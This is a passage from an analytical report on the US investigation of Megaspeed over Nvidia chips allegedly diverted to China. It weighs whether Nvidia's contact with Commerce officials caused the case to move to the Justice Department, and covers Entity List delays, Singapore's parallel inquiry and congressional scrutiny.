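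Prosecutors normally say little about an open investigation, but the departments chose to comment publicly on this one and used the opportunity to praise Lutnick and Blanche. They may have omitted details to avoid helping the defence at trial. Even so, a single date would have revealed little about the evidence against Megaspeed and would have made their account much easier to check.

### What a charged case looks like

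In the same statement, the departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That figure counts charges, not convictions, and is consistent with CBS's report that dozens of other cases stalled inside Commerce in 2025.

The departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties for export violations compared with the Biden administration, but they do not say which figures they are comparing. They can hardly be comparing the two administrations' totals, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion.

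One completed prosecution shows how a chip case can work when investigators have good access. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a scheme to supply Chinese businesses with $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including the H100 and H200, CyberScoop reported. Hsu ordered chips from the computer maker Lenovo and falsely said they were for an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025 BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta before it left the country. Hsu then used a network of warehouses around New York, where BIS investigators allege workers opened Lenovo's packages and put a fake company name on the chips, according to The Wire China.

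BIS agents wrote affidavits in that case and Justice Department lawyers prosecuted it, which is the usual division of labour. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, the maximum under the smuggling statute.

The Megaspeed case is harder than Hsu's in several ways. Hsu's chips passed through the United States, where agents could seize them, while Megaspeed's servers could travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the country. Hsu was within reach of an American court, but Alice Huang is not known to be in the United States, and if she is in China, the Chinese government is unlikely to hand her over. Hsu's lie to Lenovo was also strong evidence that he knew the sale was illegal, and investigators have published nothing comparable about Megaspeed.

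Private messages can supply that kind of evidence. In another case, prosecutors allege that three people conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to court records that Fortune (2026) describes, one of them, Zheng, asked for references to China to be removed from a document because they would attract the US government's attention. Zheng allegedly replied that "no one can hold it as evidence against us" when told that other people had already seen the details. Similar messages among Megaspeed's managers would help prosecutors more than another tally of missing servers, though prosecutors would still have to connect the messages to a shipment.

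### The case in December 2026

The Megaspeed investigation remains open, and prosecutors have announced no charges. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed and other companies over concerns that Nvidia's best chips had reached China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). He blamed brokers who lied and falsified records to get servers into the country, and said the department had charged many of them.

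The department has gone much further in defending Nvidia. On 3 December an unnamed Justice Department official told Newsweek that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or the company (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Three days later, ABC asked Blanche whether the department had evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia, and he said "absolutely not". He added that the department did have investigations involving Nvidia, but said this was because of the company's position and its business partners, not any crime it might have committed.

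Blanche reached that conclusion without a formal investigation of Huang. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he relied on findings from the investigations of Megaspeed and Super Micro, and that his conclusion could change as those investigations continued (Rosenzweig-Ziff, Banco and colleagues, 2026, *US Justice Department did not open probe into Jensen Huang before reinstatement*). Investigators looking into a customer would probably notice an email in which Huang approved an illegal sale, but they would be less likely to find evidence that required a search of his own messages.

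Two of those people also said that Nvidia was not a "target" of the investigations and had supplied documents and interviews. Prosecutors use "target" for someone they already have substantial evidence against and expect to charge. A company that is not a target can still be a "subject", which means that prosecutors are examining its conduct. The sources did not say whether Nvidia was a subject.

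Nvidia could have broken the export rules even if there is no evidence of a crime. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told senators on 3 December that he did not think Nvidia had ever supplied restricted chips to a buyer it expected to send them on to China. That would be a good defence to a charge of wilful smuggling, which depends on what the company knew, but it would not necessarily protect Nvidia in an administrative case. There, BIS need not prove knowledge if an unlicensed shipment went to a company with a Chinese parent.

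Huang's public statements about smuggling have also changed. In May 2025, the month Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, he told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. In December 2026, he told the same committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors or BIS would want to know what Nvidia's staff had told him by May 2025, since US authorities had been asking about Megaspeed since late 2024. He could have learned of the smuggling between the two statements, and a wrong statement to reporters is not an export violation.

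## Whether Nvidia's contact caused the move

The reporting on Megaspeed is clearer about the order of events than about their cause. In its summary, which qcp reproduced, the Times says the case went to the Justice Department "after a top Nvidia executive reached out". Some of the unnamed officials plainly believed that the contact led to the move. But as YAC News points out, the sequence does not show that Teter's phone call led to the orders restricting the agents, or that those orders changed any decision in the case.

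Anyone who thinks Nvidia's contact derailed the investigation has to accept five claims:

1. Commerce agents were still actively investigating Megaspeed in August 2025.
2. Nvidia reached them through Jeffrey Kessler, their political superior.
3. Commerce's work then stopped.
4. It would not have stopped at that time without the contact.
5. Stopping weakened the case.

The claim that the case was weakened is separate from the claim that Nvidia's contact caused the move, because the contact could have caused the move without harming the case, or could even have helped it.

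### From August to the pause

Teter testified under oath that BIS officials told him about an "ongoing investigation", which supports the Times's sources, who said the inquiry was still going. But an investigation can be open while agents do little work on it. In the summer of 2025 Marine Link, a shipping news site, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that BIS was "nearly paralyzed". The report was about rules and licences, not enforcement, and the agents had visited Megaspeed as recently as June. Still, nobody has published what the agents did in July or August. If they had already slowed down before Teter phoned Kessler, his call can't have caused the slowdown.

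It is odd that Teter mentioned Kessler's permission, because Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for records in May and the company already had a way to reach them. One innocent explanation is that BIS had become hard to talk to. Marine Link's sources said the bureau had "stifled communications with industry representatives", so a careful lawyer might well have asked the under secretary before writing to his staff. The agents declined a meeting, so if the contact did stop the work, it must have done so indirectly, through the orders to the agents or the alarm that the emails caused.

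Unnamed people say Commerce then stopped its work, and neither department has contradicted them. The order to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler may have slowed the agents before any formal pause. If so, the "sudden halt" followed weeks of slower work.

### Other reasons the work might have stopped

The weakest of the five claims is that the work would have continued without Nvidia's contact. The best evidence for it comes from unnamed people who told the Times that officials moved the case because Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have compromised it. If prosecutors gave that reason themselves, the contact at least partly caused the move, but if agents merely assumed it, the claim depends mostly on timing.

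How strongly the timing suggests that Nvidia's contact caused the move depends on when prosecutors took over the case, and nobody has published that date. Suppose they were going to take it over anyway in the 18 months after the June 2025 visit, and every month was equally likely. The chance that they would do so in the last four months of 2025 is 4 in 18, or about 22%, so a coincidence would be unremarkable. If they took over within two weeks of Teter's emails, the chance of that timing by coincidence falls to about 3%.

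Several other events in those months could each have slowed a Commerce investigation involving China, though none explains why the Justice Department would ask for the case. Dan Clutch, a former acting director of the bureau's Office of Export Enforcement, joined the machinery maker Caterpillar in August, and Kevin Kurland left in December after 28 years at BIS. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes a bureau with too few staff, too little direction and a growing workload. A government shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November. On 30 October Trump agreed a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Commerce then suspended a new rule that had extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

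Suspicions about Alice Huang might explain that. According to Public Trust Tracker, unnamed sources told the Times that officials briefed Trump in October 2025 on Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman they presumed to be a spy. Trump has said he had not heard about it by his trip to China in May 2026. If the briefing took place, officials were discussing a possible Chinese agent at about the time Commerce's work stopped. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, is responsible for catching foreign spies. It could have wanted Commerce's agents off the case and not told them why. The agents would then have seen a sudden, unexplained halt soon after an alarming email from Nvidia. No published account reports that this happened, but it fits the known dates about as well as the fear of taint does.

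Nvidia's contact may also have only sped up a move that was coming anyway. If prosecutors had planned to take the case in early 2026 and the emails made them act in November, the contact determined when the pause came but did not cause the move itself. It is much easier to defend the claim that, without the contact, the investigation would not have stopped when it did than the claim that it would not have stopped at all.

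### The CBS News investigation

On 3 December 2026 Josh Boswell and Isabel Vincent of CBS News, citing "multiple sources" including at least one former official, reported that Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The sources said that in 2025 Commerce investigators grew so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began "channeling probes to the FBI". Commerce normally handles export cases, but FBI agents can take a case to prosecutors without asking Commerce's leaders.

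According to the report, dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped that year. The former official who said cases "died inside Commerce" added that staff were "not empowered to pursue the enforcement of the law to its fullest extent", according to Political Wire.

"Interference" could mean several things, such as insisting on approving every subpoena or ordering agents to close a file, but only the second is clearly an attempt to end a case. Second-hand accounts have stated the claim more strongly. CBS's opening sentence refers to frustration and interference, while Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026) describes Lutnick as allegedly trying to halt the investigations.

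CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had covered similar ground on 16 November. In it, former officials complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging" and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Vincent worked on both reports, and some of the same people may have spoken for both, so the reports are best treated as one body of testimony. Some of those people may also have talked to the Times. Former officials know firsthand how the department worked, but its leaders pushed some of them out, which gives those officials reason to think badly of the leaders.

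A Commerce spokesperson said in November that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules". In a joint statement, Commerce and the Justice Department credited Lutnick personally with the Megaspeed investigation. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

### What other cases suggest about this one

A pattern of stalled cases makes it more plausible that someone at Commerce slowed the Megaspeed investigation, but less plausible that Nvidia's contact was needed. If dozens of other chip cases stalled without a call from Nvidia's lawyer, the Megaspeed case would probably have stalled without one too.

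Nvidia could have led to the pattern if Teter's call prompted the order to clear contact with the company through Kessler. The order covered all contact with Nvidia, not just contact about Megaspeed, and almost every investigation into smuggled Nvidia chips needs the company's sales records at some stage. The call could therefore have slowed dozens of cases. Testing this requires knowing whether the other cases slowed before or after the call, but CBS's sources give only the year.

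Commerce also seems to have held back on Chinese issues in which Nvidia had no obvious stake. iTiger's *Senators question why US agency pushed out officials working on Chinese threats* reports senators' complaints that investigations of Chinese telecoms companies and other Chinese issues had stalled under Lutnick. The department also withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones and shelved one for heavy trucks and buses. A different part of Commerce handled that work under different laws, so the complaints are weak evidence of what happened to BIS's agents. But they suggest the department was cautious about China in general.

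Some chip cases did move forward. The Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025 that it had shut down Hsu's smuggling ring, according to a letter from Rep. Amo's office. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro charges in March 2026. That case resembles the suspicions about Megaspeed because a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee describes chips bound for South-east Asia that the company allegedly diverted to China.

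These prosecutions do not refute CBS's sources. Cases may have progressed once prosecutors had them and stalled when they stayed at Commerce, which would explain how six investigations led to charges while dozens did not advance. That would also give agents a good reason to want the Megaspeed case transferred. But the six may have been easier cases, with suspects and warehouses inside the United States.

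### Whether the pause weakened the case

The pause came at a bad time for finding servers, because Megaspeed gave up its largest known site within months. How much the pause hurt the case depends on what the Justice Department did next. The case lost very little if prosecutors sent subpoenas to the server makers a week later, but some evidence is probably gone if nobody worked on the case until 2026. About a year has passed since the reported pause without any charges, while Hsu's case took ten months from the seized shipment to the announcement. But the Megaspeed case would be slow whichever department ran it, because most of the evidence is abroad.

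If CBS's sources are right, the Commerce agents needed Kessler's approval to contact their most important witness. The case would probably have continued under that restriction had it stayed at Commerce, so moving it to criminal prosecutors could easily have helped it. Critics tend to compare the pause instead with a vigorous investigation by agents who were "deep into" their work.

### A routine handover

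The simplest explanation, which the joint statement published by the US Department of Justice seems to imply, is that the move had nothing to do with Nvidia. In this account, agents visited Megaspeed, found signs of a crime and passed the case to prosecutors, who asked Commerce to pause for the usual reasons.

On this account, the interview with Alice Huang could plausibly have triggered the move. If she played down her role to BIS agents, as she did to Singapore's police, and the agents could prove it, they had evidence of a possible crime separate from any missing chips. Prosecutors would then have had reason to get involved within weeks.

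The agents' reported surprise is harder to reconcile with a routine referral. Investigators who refer a case for prosecution normally write the referral, brief the prosecutors and keep working with them, so they would not usually describe the result as a sudden halt. Senior officials could have arranged the handover without the agents, but that would be less routine. The two orders to the agents would also have to be a coincidence, or a general policy that happened to be introduced that summer.

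### Pressure inside Commerce

A more troubling explanation is that Nvidia's call led Kessler or someone else at Commerce to slow the investigation. The two orders fit this explanation well, since whoever gave them would have known they would hamper the agents.

Pressure of this kind explains a slowdown better than the move to the Justice Department. An official who wanted the case to go nowhere could have left it with the restricted agents. Handing it to prosecutors meant losing control of it and exposed Megaspeed's managers, and possibly Nvidia, to a criminal investigation. Kessler's "by the book" reply is also weak evidence against pressure.

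If there was pressure, something else must have moved the case to the Justice Department. Either prosecutors noticed the trouble and stepped in, or agents sought help.

### Trump's remark about delay

On 16 November 2026 Trump said of Commerce Secretary Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker. Trump was almost certainly talking about something other than the Megaspeed investigation, though out of context the quote could be read as an admission that Lutnick held up the investigation.

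That week's argument was over new limits on chip sales. On 11 November, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Lutnick had stalled the curbs again after an Oval Office confrontation, although Trump had approved action three times. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about Commerce's delay in implementing controls on certain Nvidia chips (Associated Press, *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*, 2026).

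After Bessent's criticism raised the question of whether Trump would punish Lutnick, Trump defended Lutnick on 16 November, saying "he's done a very good job", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick* (2026). In that context, "it" most likely meant the new export controls. BIS issued its rule on remote computing three days later.

Trump could instead have meant the blacklisting of Megaspeed, which Bessent had also raised. Bessent said the Treasury had wanted it "for months" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Trump is less likely to have meant the smuggling investigations. CBS published its first report on them the same day, but the public feud with Bessent was about restrictions on sales.

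The remark is thus weak evidence that Lutnick was slow to restrict Nvidia's business, and the word "might" makes it weaker. It somewhat supports the idea that Commerce's leaders were reluctant to act against the company, but it barely helps explain why agents stopped working on Megaspeed a year earlier.

### Prosecutors protecting the case

The Times's sources favour the explanation that prosecutors took over because of Nvidia's contact, to save the case. Stanciuc likewise puts the officials' fear of taint directly before the Justice Department's request for a pause. This explanation accounts for why the agents were surprised and why the request came from prosecutors.

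Kessler had already spoken with Nvidia, but moving the case could prevent further conversations of that kind from affecting it. Prosecutors could also tell a jury that people with no ties to Nvidia had decided whom to charge.

This explanation requires someone to have told prosecutors about the emails. In the published accounts, the agents forwarded them to Kessler, who had little reason to send the Justice Department evidence of his own mistake. A Commerce lawyer or one of the agents might have told prosecutors. If an agent did, this explanation partly overlaps with the one CBS's sources suggest.

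The joint statement slightly weakens the idea that prosecutors were worried about Kessler's role, because it describes the Justice Department and BIS as "working together" and Kessler still runs BIS. If they were worried, they presumably arranged for the BIS staff on the case to answer to someone else, though neither department has said so.

### Agents looking for help

CBS's sources describe agents who felt blocked at Commerce and took their cases to the FBI. Teter's emails and the two orders gave the Megaspeed agents more reason than most to do the same. An FBI agent who received the case would have brought in prosecutors, who might then have asked Commerce to pause. To an outsider, that request would look the same as the one the Times describes.

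The phrase "sudden halt" fits this explanation less well, because agents who had asked for help would have known what might follow. They may have hoped to work alongside the FBI and been excluded, or one or two of them may have gone to the FBI without telling the others. CBS's findings are about dozens of cases, and a general habit of going to the FBI doesn't show that anyone took this case there.

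If agents asked for help or prosecutors stepped in to keep the case from being tainted, Nvidia's contact may have contributed to a move that helped the case. Headlines that pair "halted" with "intervention" can obscure this possibility. If Nvidia wanted less scrutiny of Megaspeed, the contact may have had the opposite effect, by turning an investigation that BIS could have ended with a fine into one that could end in prison sentences. If the contact was improper, it would still deserve criticism, because a company shouldn't get credit when others fix a problem it caused.

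A combination of these two explanations fits the published accounts best: Teter's emails and the orders alarmed the agents, prosecutors heard about it, and the prosecutors took the case away from Kessler's bureau. But nearly all the evidence for this comes from unnamed people, and a suspicion of spying or an ordinary criminal referral could have led to much the same events.

### Records that could decide between them

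The government already holds the records that would show which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Record | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine handover | The Justice Department's request to Commerce, with its date and reasons | A request from before Teter's first call, or one that cites only evidence against Megaspeed | A request that cites Kessler or Nvidia's contact |
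| Pressure inside Commerce | The two orders, and a log of the agents' subpoenas, interviews and records requests | Work on Megaspeed drops soon after the call or the orders | Work continues at the same pace until the Justice Department's request |
| Protecting the case from taint | Messages between prosecutors and Commerce staff after Teter's emails | Prosecutors discuss Kessler's role before they ask for a pause | Prosecutors learn of the emails only after asking |
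| Agents looking for help | The first message about Megaspeed between a BIS agent and the FBI or prosecutors | An agent writes first and complains of obstruction | The Justice Department writes first, or the exchange predates both the call and the orders |

The log of the agents' work would be useful only if compared with their work on BIS cases unrelated to Nvidia. If the agents took ten investigative steps a month on Megaspeed before Teter's call and two a month afterwards, the drop would look like the result of pressure. But if the unrelated cases also fell from ten steps to two in the same weeks, staff losses or a general policy would be a better explanation. Other Nvidia cases would make a poor comparison because the order about contact with the company would have affected them too.

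Releasing the date of the Justice Department's request could rule out the most explanations while disclosing the least. If the request came before Teter's first call to Kessler, Nvidia's contact did not cause it. If it came within days of his August emails, coincidence would be hard to believe. A request from November or December would be the hardest to interpret, because by then the Times had published its long article on Megaspeed, Singapore's police had confirmed their own investigation, and officials had reportedly told the president that Jensen Huang was close to a suspected spy.

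## Blocking sales to Megaspeed and helping Singapore's inquiry

An export investigation does not by itself stop a company from buying more chips. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the US government did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed received most of its chips in between.

### Three ways to cut off a buyer

A chip maker can refuse to supply a customer, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. BIS can also tell particular suppliers, in an "is informed" letter, that they need a licence to ship to a named customer. Or the government can put the customer on the Entity List, which binds every supplier.

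| | No-sell list | Licence letter | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nvidia | BIS | An interagency committee chaired by Commerce, by majority vote |
| Whom it binds | Nvidia | The companies that receive the letter | Anyone, anywhere, who supplies goods covered by US export rules |
| Evidence needed | None | An "unacceptable risk" of a restricted use or diversion | Specific facts giving reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in harmful activity or may become involved |
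| Speed | Same day | Same day, once officials agree | Up to 30 days for a vote, then time to publish the rule |

Nvidia has received such letters. In August 2022, BIS used one to immediately require licences for sales of the A100 and H100 to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule. The letters are private, so the public usually learns of one only when a recipient tells its shareholders. No letter about Megaspeed is publicly known. If BIS had sent one to Nvidia and the main server makers in the summer of 2025, it could have stopped most deliveries within days, though any server maker it overlooked could have kept delivering.

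Bot Mutiny notes that the government can add a company to the Entity List without warning it or asking for comments. The November listing covers Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, its subsidiary Speedmatrix, the data-centre company MSFusion, two other Megaspeed companies and Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that had paid Megaspeed large deposits. Alibaba said it would use every legal means to protect its rights.

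The listing affected chip sales less than it would have a year earlier, because four days before it BIS had begun requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, unless the customer was American. The listing added a presumption that officials would refuse Megaspeed a licence, and it extended the licence requirement to other American-controlled goods, such as spare parts and software.

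A listing does not remove chips a company already has, and it may not cover the company's affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on affiliates of listed companies suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, the bureau generally has to name each new affiliate to cover it. New companies can appear quickly. Swiftdata was about a month old when it bought Megaspeed.

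### Deliveries after Nvidia's ban

Nvidia's ban began in June 2025 according to Jensen Huang and the joint statement published by the US Department of Justice, but in October according to Teter. Both dates could be right if Nvidia refused new orders in June and stopped the remaining deliveries in October, but neither Huang nor Teter has given that explanation.

Chips kept arriving after both dates. The GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia in November 2025 accounted for roughly a sixth of its known spending on Nvidia equipment. The trade records used for that total run to February 2026, though this may only be where the data ended.

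The November delivery most likely came from earlier orders. Nvidia announced the GB300 in March 2025 and expected its partners to start selling systems in the second half of the year, so a customer who ordered in spring might well have waited until November. Senator Tom Cotton (2025), a Republican, told Howard Lutnick in an October letter that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia over the summer. He was summarising a New York Times investigation, so his letter is not separate evidence. If the Times was right, Megaspeed either ordered the chips before it stopped or bought them from someone else.

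Server makers could have delivered them without breaking Nvidia's ban, which does not bind other companies. They might have had chips in stock or signed contracts they could not cancel cheaply. If Nvidia had told them why it was cutting Megaspeed off, they would have had a red flag to investigate before shipping. Nobody has said publicly whether Nvidia told them.

Another company could also have resold the chips to Megaspeed. Transfers between Megaspeed's own affiliates can look like purchases in customs data, but that is a poor explanation for a model so new that few companies had any.

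The public evidence does not show which of these happened. Nvidia could probably find out by checking when it shipped each chip and to which server maker. Chips shipped before June would point to old orders. Chips shipped after October would mean the ban had failed, perhaps because a server maker had not told Nvidia who the customer was.

According to Cotton's letter, US officials had found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre, so Megaspeed does not seem to have needed the new hardware urgently. But it may have wanted the newest model for a particular customer, and its agreement with Apex had a deadline of February 2026.

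### The quarrel over the Entity List

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that other parts of the Trump administration wanted to blacklist Megaspeed long before Commerce did. Its unnamed sources said White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers to act since autumn 2025. Officials also repeatedly warned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in meetings of deputies.

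The dispute came to a head at a White House meeting on 5 November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the list. Lutnick reportedly replied, "I don't know. I'll look into it." One source found this hard to believe, because Lutnick had personally received a memo describing the problems with Megaspeed. Cotton had also written to him about the company more than a year earlier.

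Two people gave CNN a similar account, according to *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026), and the Financial Times separately reported that Commerce was delaying the listing. Bessent then made the complaint publicly, telling CNBC on 13 November that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

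The delay is therefore better documented than Nvidia's contact with Commerce, though much of the evidence comes from Lutnick's opponents inside the administration. Curi and Caputo also write that Kessler "abruptly stopped" the Megaspeed investigation, which is harsher than the Times's account that the Justice Department requested a pause.

Bessent's remark is only partly right about how the list works. Commerce does chair the committee, and BIS publishes the committee's decisions. But under Supplement No. 5 to Part 744 of the export regulations, any department on the committee can propose a company for the list. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president.

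Bessent and his allies may even have had enough votes to restrict Megaspeed. The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but Treasury, State and Defense would make up three of its five members if the Treasury took part. The Treasury joins only "where appropriate", and without it State and Defense would be two of four members, one short of a majority. Rogelberg's article overstates Commerce's control when it says only Commerce had the power to restrict Megaspeed.

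It is unclear whether any department made a formal proposal. If one did and Commerce never circulated it, Commerce is to blame for the delay. If none did, the other departments had not used an obvious option while complaining about Lutnick.

Curi and Caputo's sources said Lutnick held back because he feared escalating the trade war with China. That is plausible, since Commerce suspended the affiliates rule after the trade truce of October 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) was still adding companies that September. But this fear could explain Commerce's reluctance to blacklist Megaspeed even if Teter had never called Kessler, so it does not show that Nvidia asked Lutnick to wait.

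Senator Maria Cantwell made a broader criticism, writing in a letter that America could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls", according to *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. EconoTimes reported that she accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite other agencies' warnings. She also argued that the delay was more damaging because Chinese companies could use chips in overseas data centres. Cantwell is a Democrat with an interest in embarrassing the administration, but Bessent agrees with her about the delay.

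Commerce did not immediately answer Axios's questions about Bessent's remark. The joint statement of 17 November did not explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List.

Six days later, the US blacklisted Megaspeed. The decision came 18 days after the White House meeting and hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS cited only a risk of diversion, which officials had reportedly known about for a year, so political pressure is probably why it acted so suddenly. New evidence might also have contributed, since Bloomberg reported that month that Blackwell chips were running in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

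### Whether to wait for the prosecutors

Officials sometimes have good reasons not to blacklist a company during a criminal investigation. A listing alerts the company and its partners that the government is investigating them, and they may destroy records or leave the country. If shipments continue, investigators can record the serial numbers and trace the machines to their recipients. A company that hopes to avoid a listing may also be more willing to hand over documents.

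A listing can also scatter the hardware. Data-centre landlords may end their contracts with a blacklisted tenant, as DayOne reportedly did with Speedmatrix, and the tenant then has to move or sell its servers. If investigators have not yet matched those servers to sales records, they may never find them all.

The concern about alerting suspects was weak here because Megaspeed already knew about the investigation. Secrecy might have mattered more for lesser-known companies that did business with Megaspeed, but BIS could have listed Megaspeed without listing them.

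Waiting to list Megaspeed may have done a lot of harm. If the government had listed it in September 2025, nobody could lawfully have delivered the November chips without a licence, except perhaps any already in transit. If a tenth of those chips later went to China, the US government would have little prospect of recovering them, and they would number about 1,750. But a mistaken listing can ruin an innocent company and is hard to reverse.

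Licence letters would have avoided much of this dilemma. BIS could have used them to stop chip deliveries while leaving Megaspeed off the public list, so landlords and lenders would have had less reason to abandon it. Megaspeed would soon have noticed that its orders were not arriving, but Nvidia's own ban would also have alerted it. If investigators wanted to trace one shipment, BIS could have licensed it. A criminal case can therefore justify delaying a listing, but it does not easily justify letting supplies continue for a year.

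There is no public evidence that prosecutors asked Commerce to delay the listing. The government went ahead with it while the criminal case was still open, so by November 2026 the listing and the case could coexist.

### Singapore's own investigation

Singapore's investigation covers several companies besides Megaspeed. The police wanted to know whether servers that these companies exported to Malaysia then went somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations.

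To prove a false declaration, police must show what a buyer told the supplier and where the servers went, and most of that evidence is abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs said investigators had to check the companies' declarations against records in the countries where the servers originated and ended up.

Super Micro, an American server maker and an important supplier, gave the police only "limited cooperation". On 7 July 2025 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which handles prosecutions, asked US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. From September 2025 they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

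Public Trust Tracker cites a Washington Post report of 12 November 2026 for Singapore's complaint that it received "limited information or assistance". The ministry used those words in a statement that day, but only about Super Micro, so the complaint does not mean that the United States refused to help with the Megaspeed case in general.

In *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, Koh (2026) linked the lack of evidence against Huang over the declarations to the limited information from the United States and other jurisdictions. More information from these jurisdictions might have changed the outcome, though records from Super Micro could also have cleared her.

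Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since February 2025. Between that month and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies in such cases with offences including fraud over server purchases, which carry up to 20 years in prison. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the US listing that the Megaspeed investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

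### How one country asks another for evidence

Police forces can ask each other for information, which is quick and suits questions such as whether a company exists or who owns it. But the FBI cannot force a private company to hand over its records just because a foreign police force asks for them.

To obtain a company's records from the United States for use in court, a government normally makes a formal request for legal assistance. Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers would send the Justice Department a description of the suspected crime, the evidence it wanted and why that evidence mattered. If the department accepted the request, a prosecutor could ask a federal judge under 18 U.S.C. 3512 to order the company to produce the records. The department would then send them to Singapore in a form its courts could use. The process often takes many months, and the department can postpone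 its help to protect an American investigation.

The ministry has not said whether Singapore made a formal request, but asking for help in "securing the company's cooperation" sounds more like an informal one. If so, the Justice Department could have encouraged Super Micro to cooperate but had no court order to enforce.

The department may also have been protecting its own case against three people tied to Super Micro. It unsealed that indictment on 19 March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors preparing those charges in late 2025 would have been wary of revealing to the company which sales interested them, and grand jury secrecy limits what they can share with foreign police. This would explain some of the silence before March but much less of it afterwards, and Singapore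 said in November that it was still waiting.

Moving the Megaspeed case from Commerce to the Justice Department may have made matters worse. Singapore approached the Justice Department and the FBI at about the time the case was leaving Commerce, and the US government shut down for six weeks that autumn. The Commerce agents were also reportedly under orders not to name Megaspeed outside their department. If that order covered foreign police, the agents who had dealt with Singapore in June could not have mentioned the company in a reply.

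### What each side got from the June check

Singapore's first request came less than two weeks after BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore. The US departments describe that visit as joint work with Singaporean law enforcement, so Singapore had some reason to expect help in return. But Singapore wanted the US government to pressure an unwilling company, while Megaspeed had received the American agents voluntarily. Singapore took its later requests to the Justice Department and the FBI, not to BIS.

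A week after Singapore published the complaint, Commerce threatened consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion" of its controls. The threat appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore. This made the complaint more awkward for Washington, because Singapore could reasonably answer that it had asked for evidence about possible evasion and received little.

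The United States may also have lost an opportunity because of this. The Singapore police impounded Alice Huang's passport on the day of the check and returned it eight months later, on 26 February 2026, and she left the same day. During those months American investigators knew where to find her and could have asked to interview her again, or sought her extradition if they had charged her with an offence the treaty covered.

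## What Congress has asked and been told

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on 2 December 2026 that he spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, about Megaspeed and then asked the bureau's enforcement officials about their investigation. Until then, details of the contact had come mostly from unnamed people. Congress has learned much less about why Commerce's work stopped, partly because its longest interviews have been with Nvidia's executives.

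### The inquiries

The chairs of the House China, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees asked questions in a joint letter on 4 November, five days before the Times article made Nvidia's contact public. By 20 November, Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials had influenced the Megaspeed case, according to Outlook India, which describes the scrutiny of Howard Lutnick's family finances as a separate matter. The Democrats' inquiry comes closest to addressing why the case moved, but House Democrats will not control committee subpoenas until they take over the House in January 2027.

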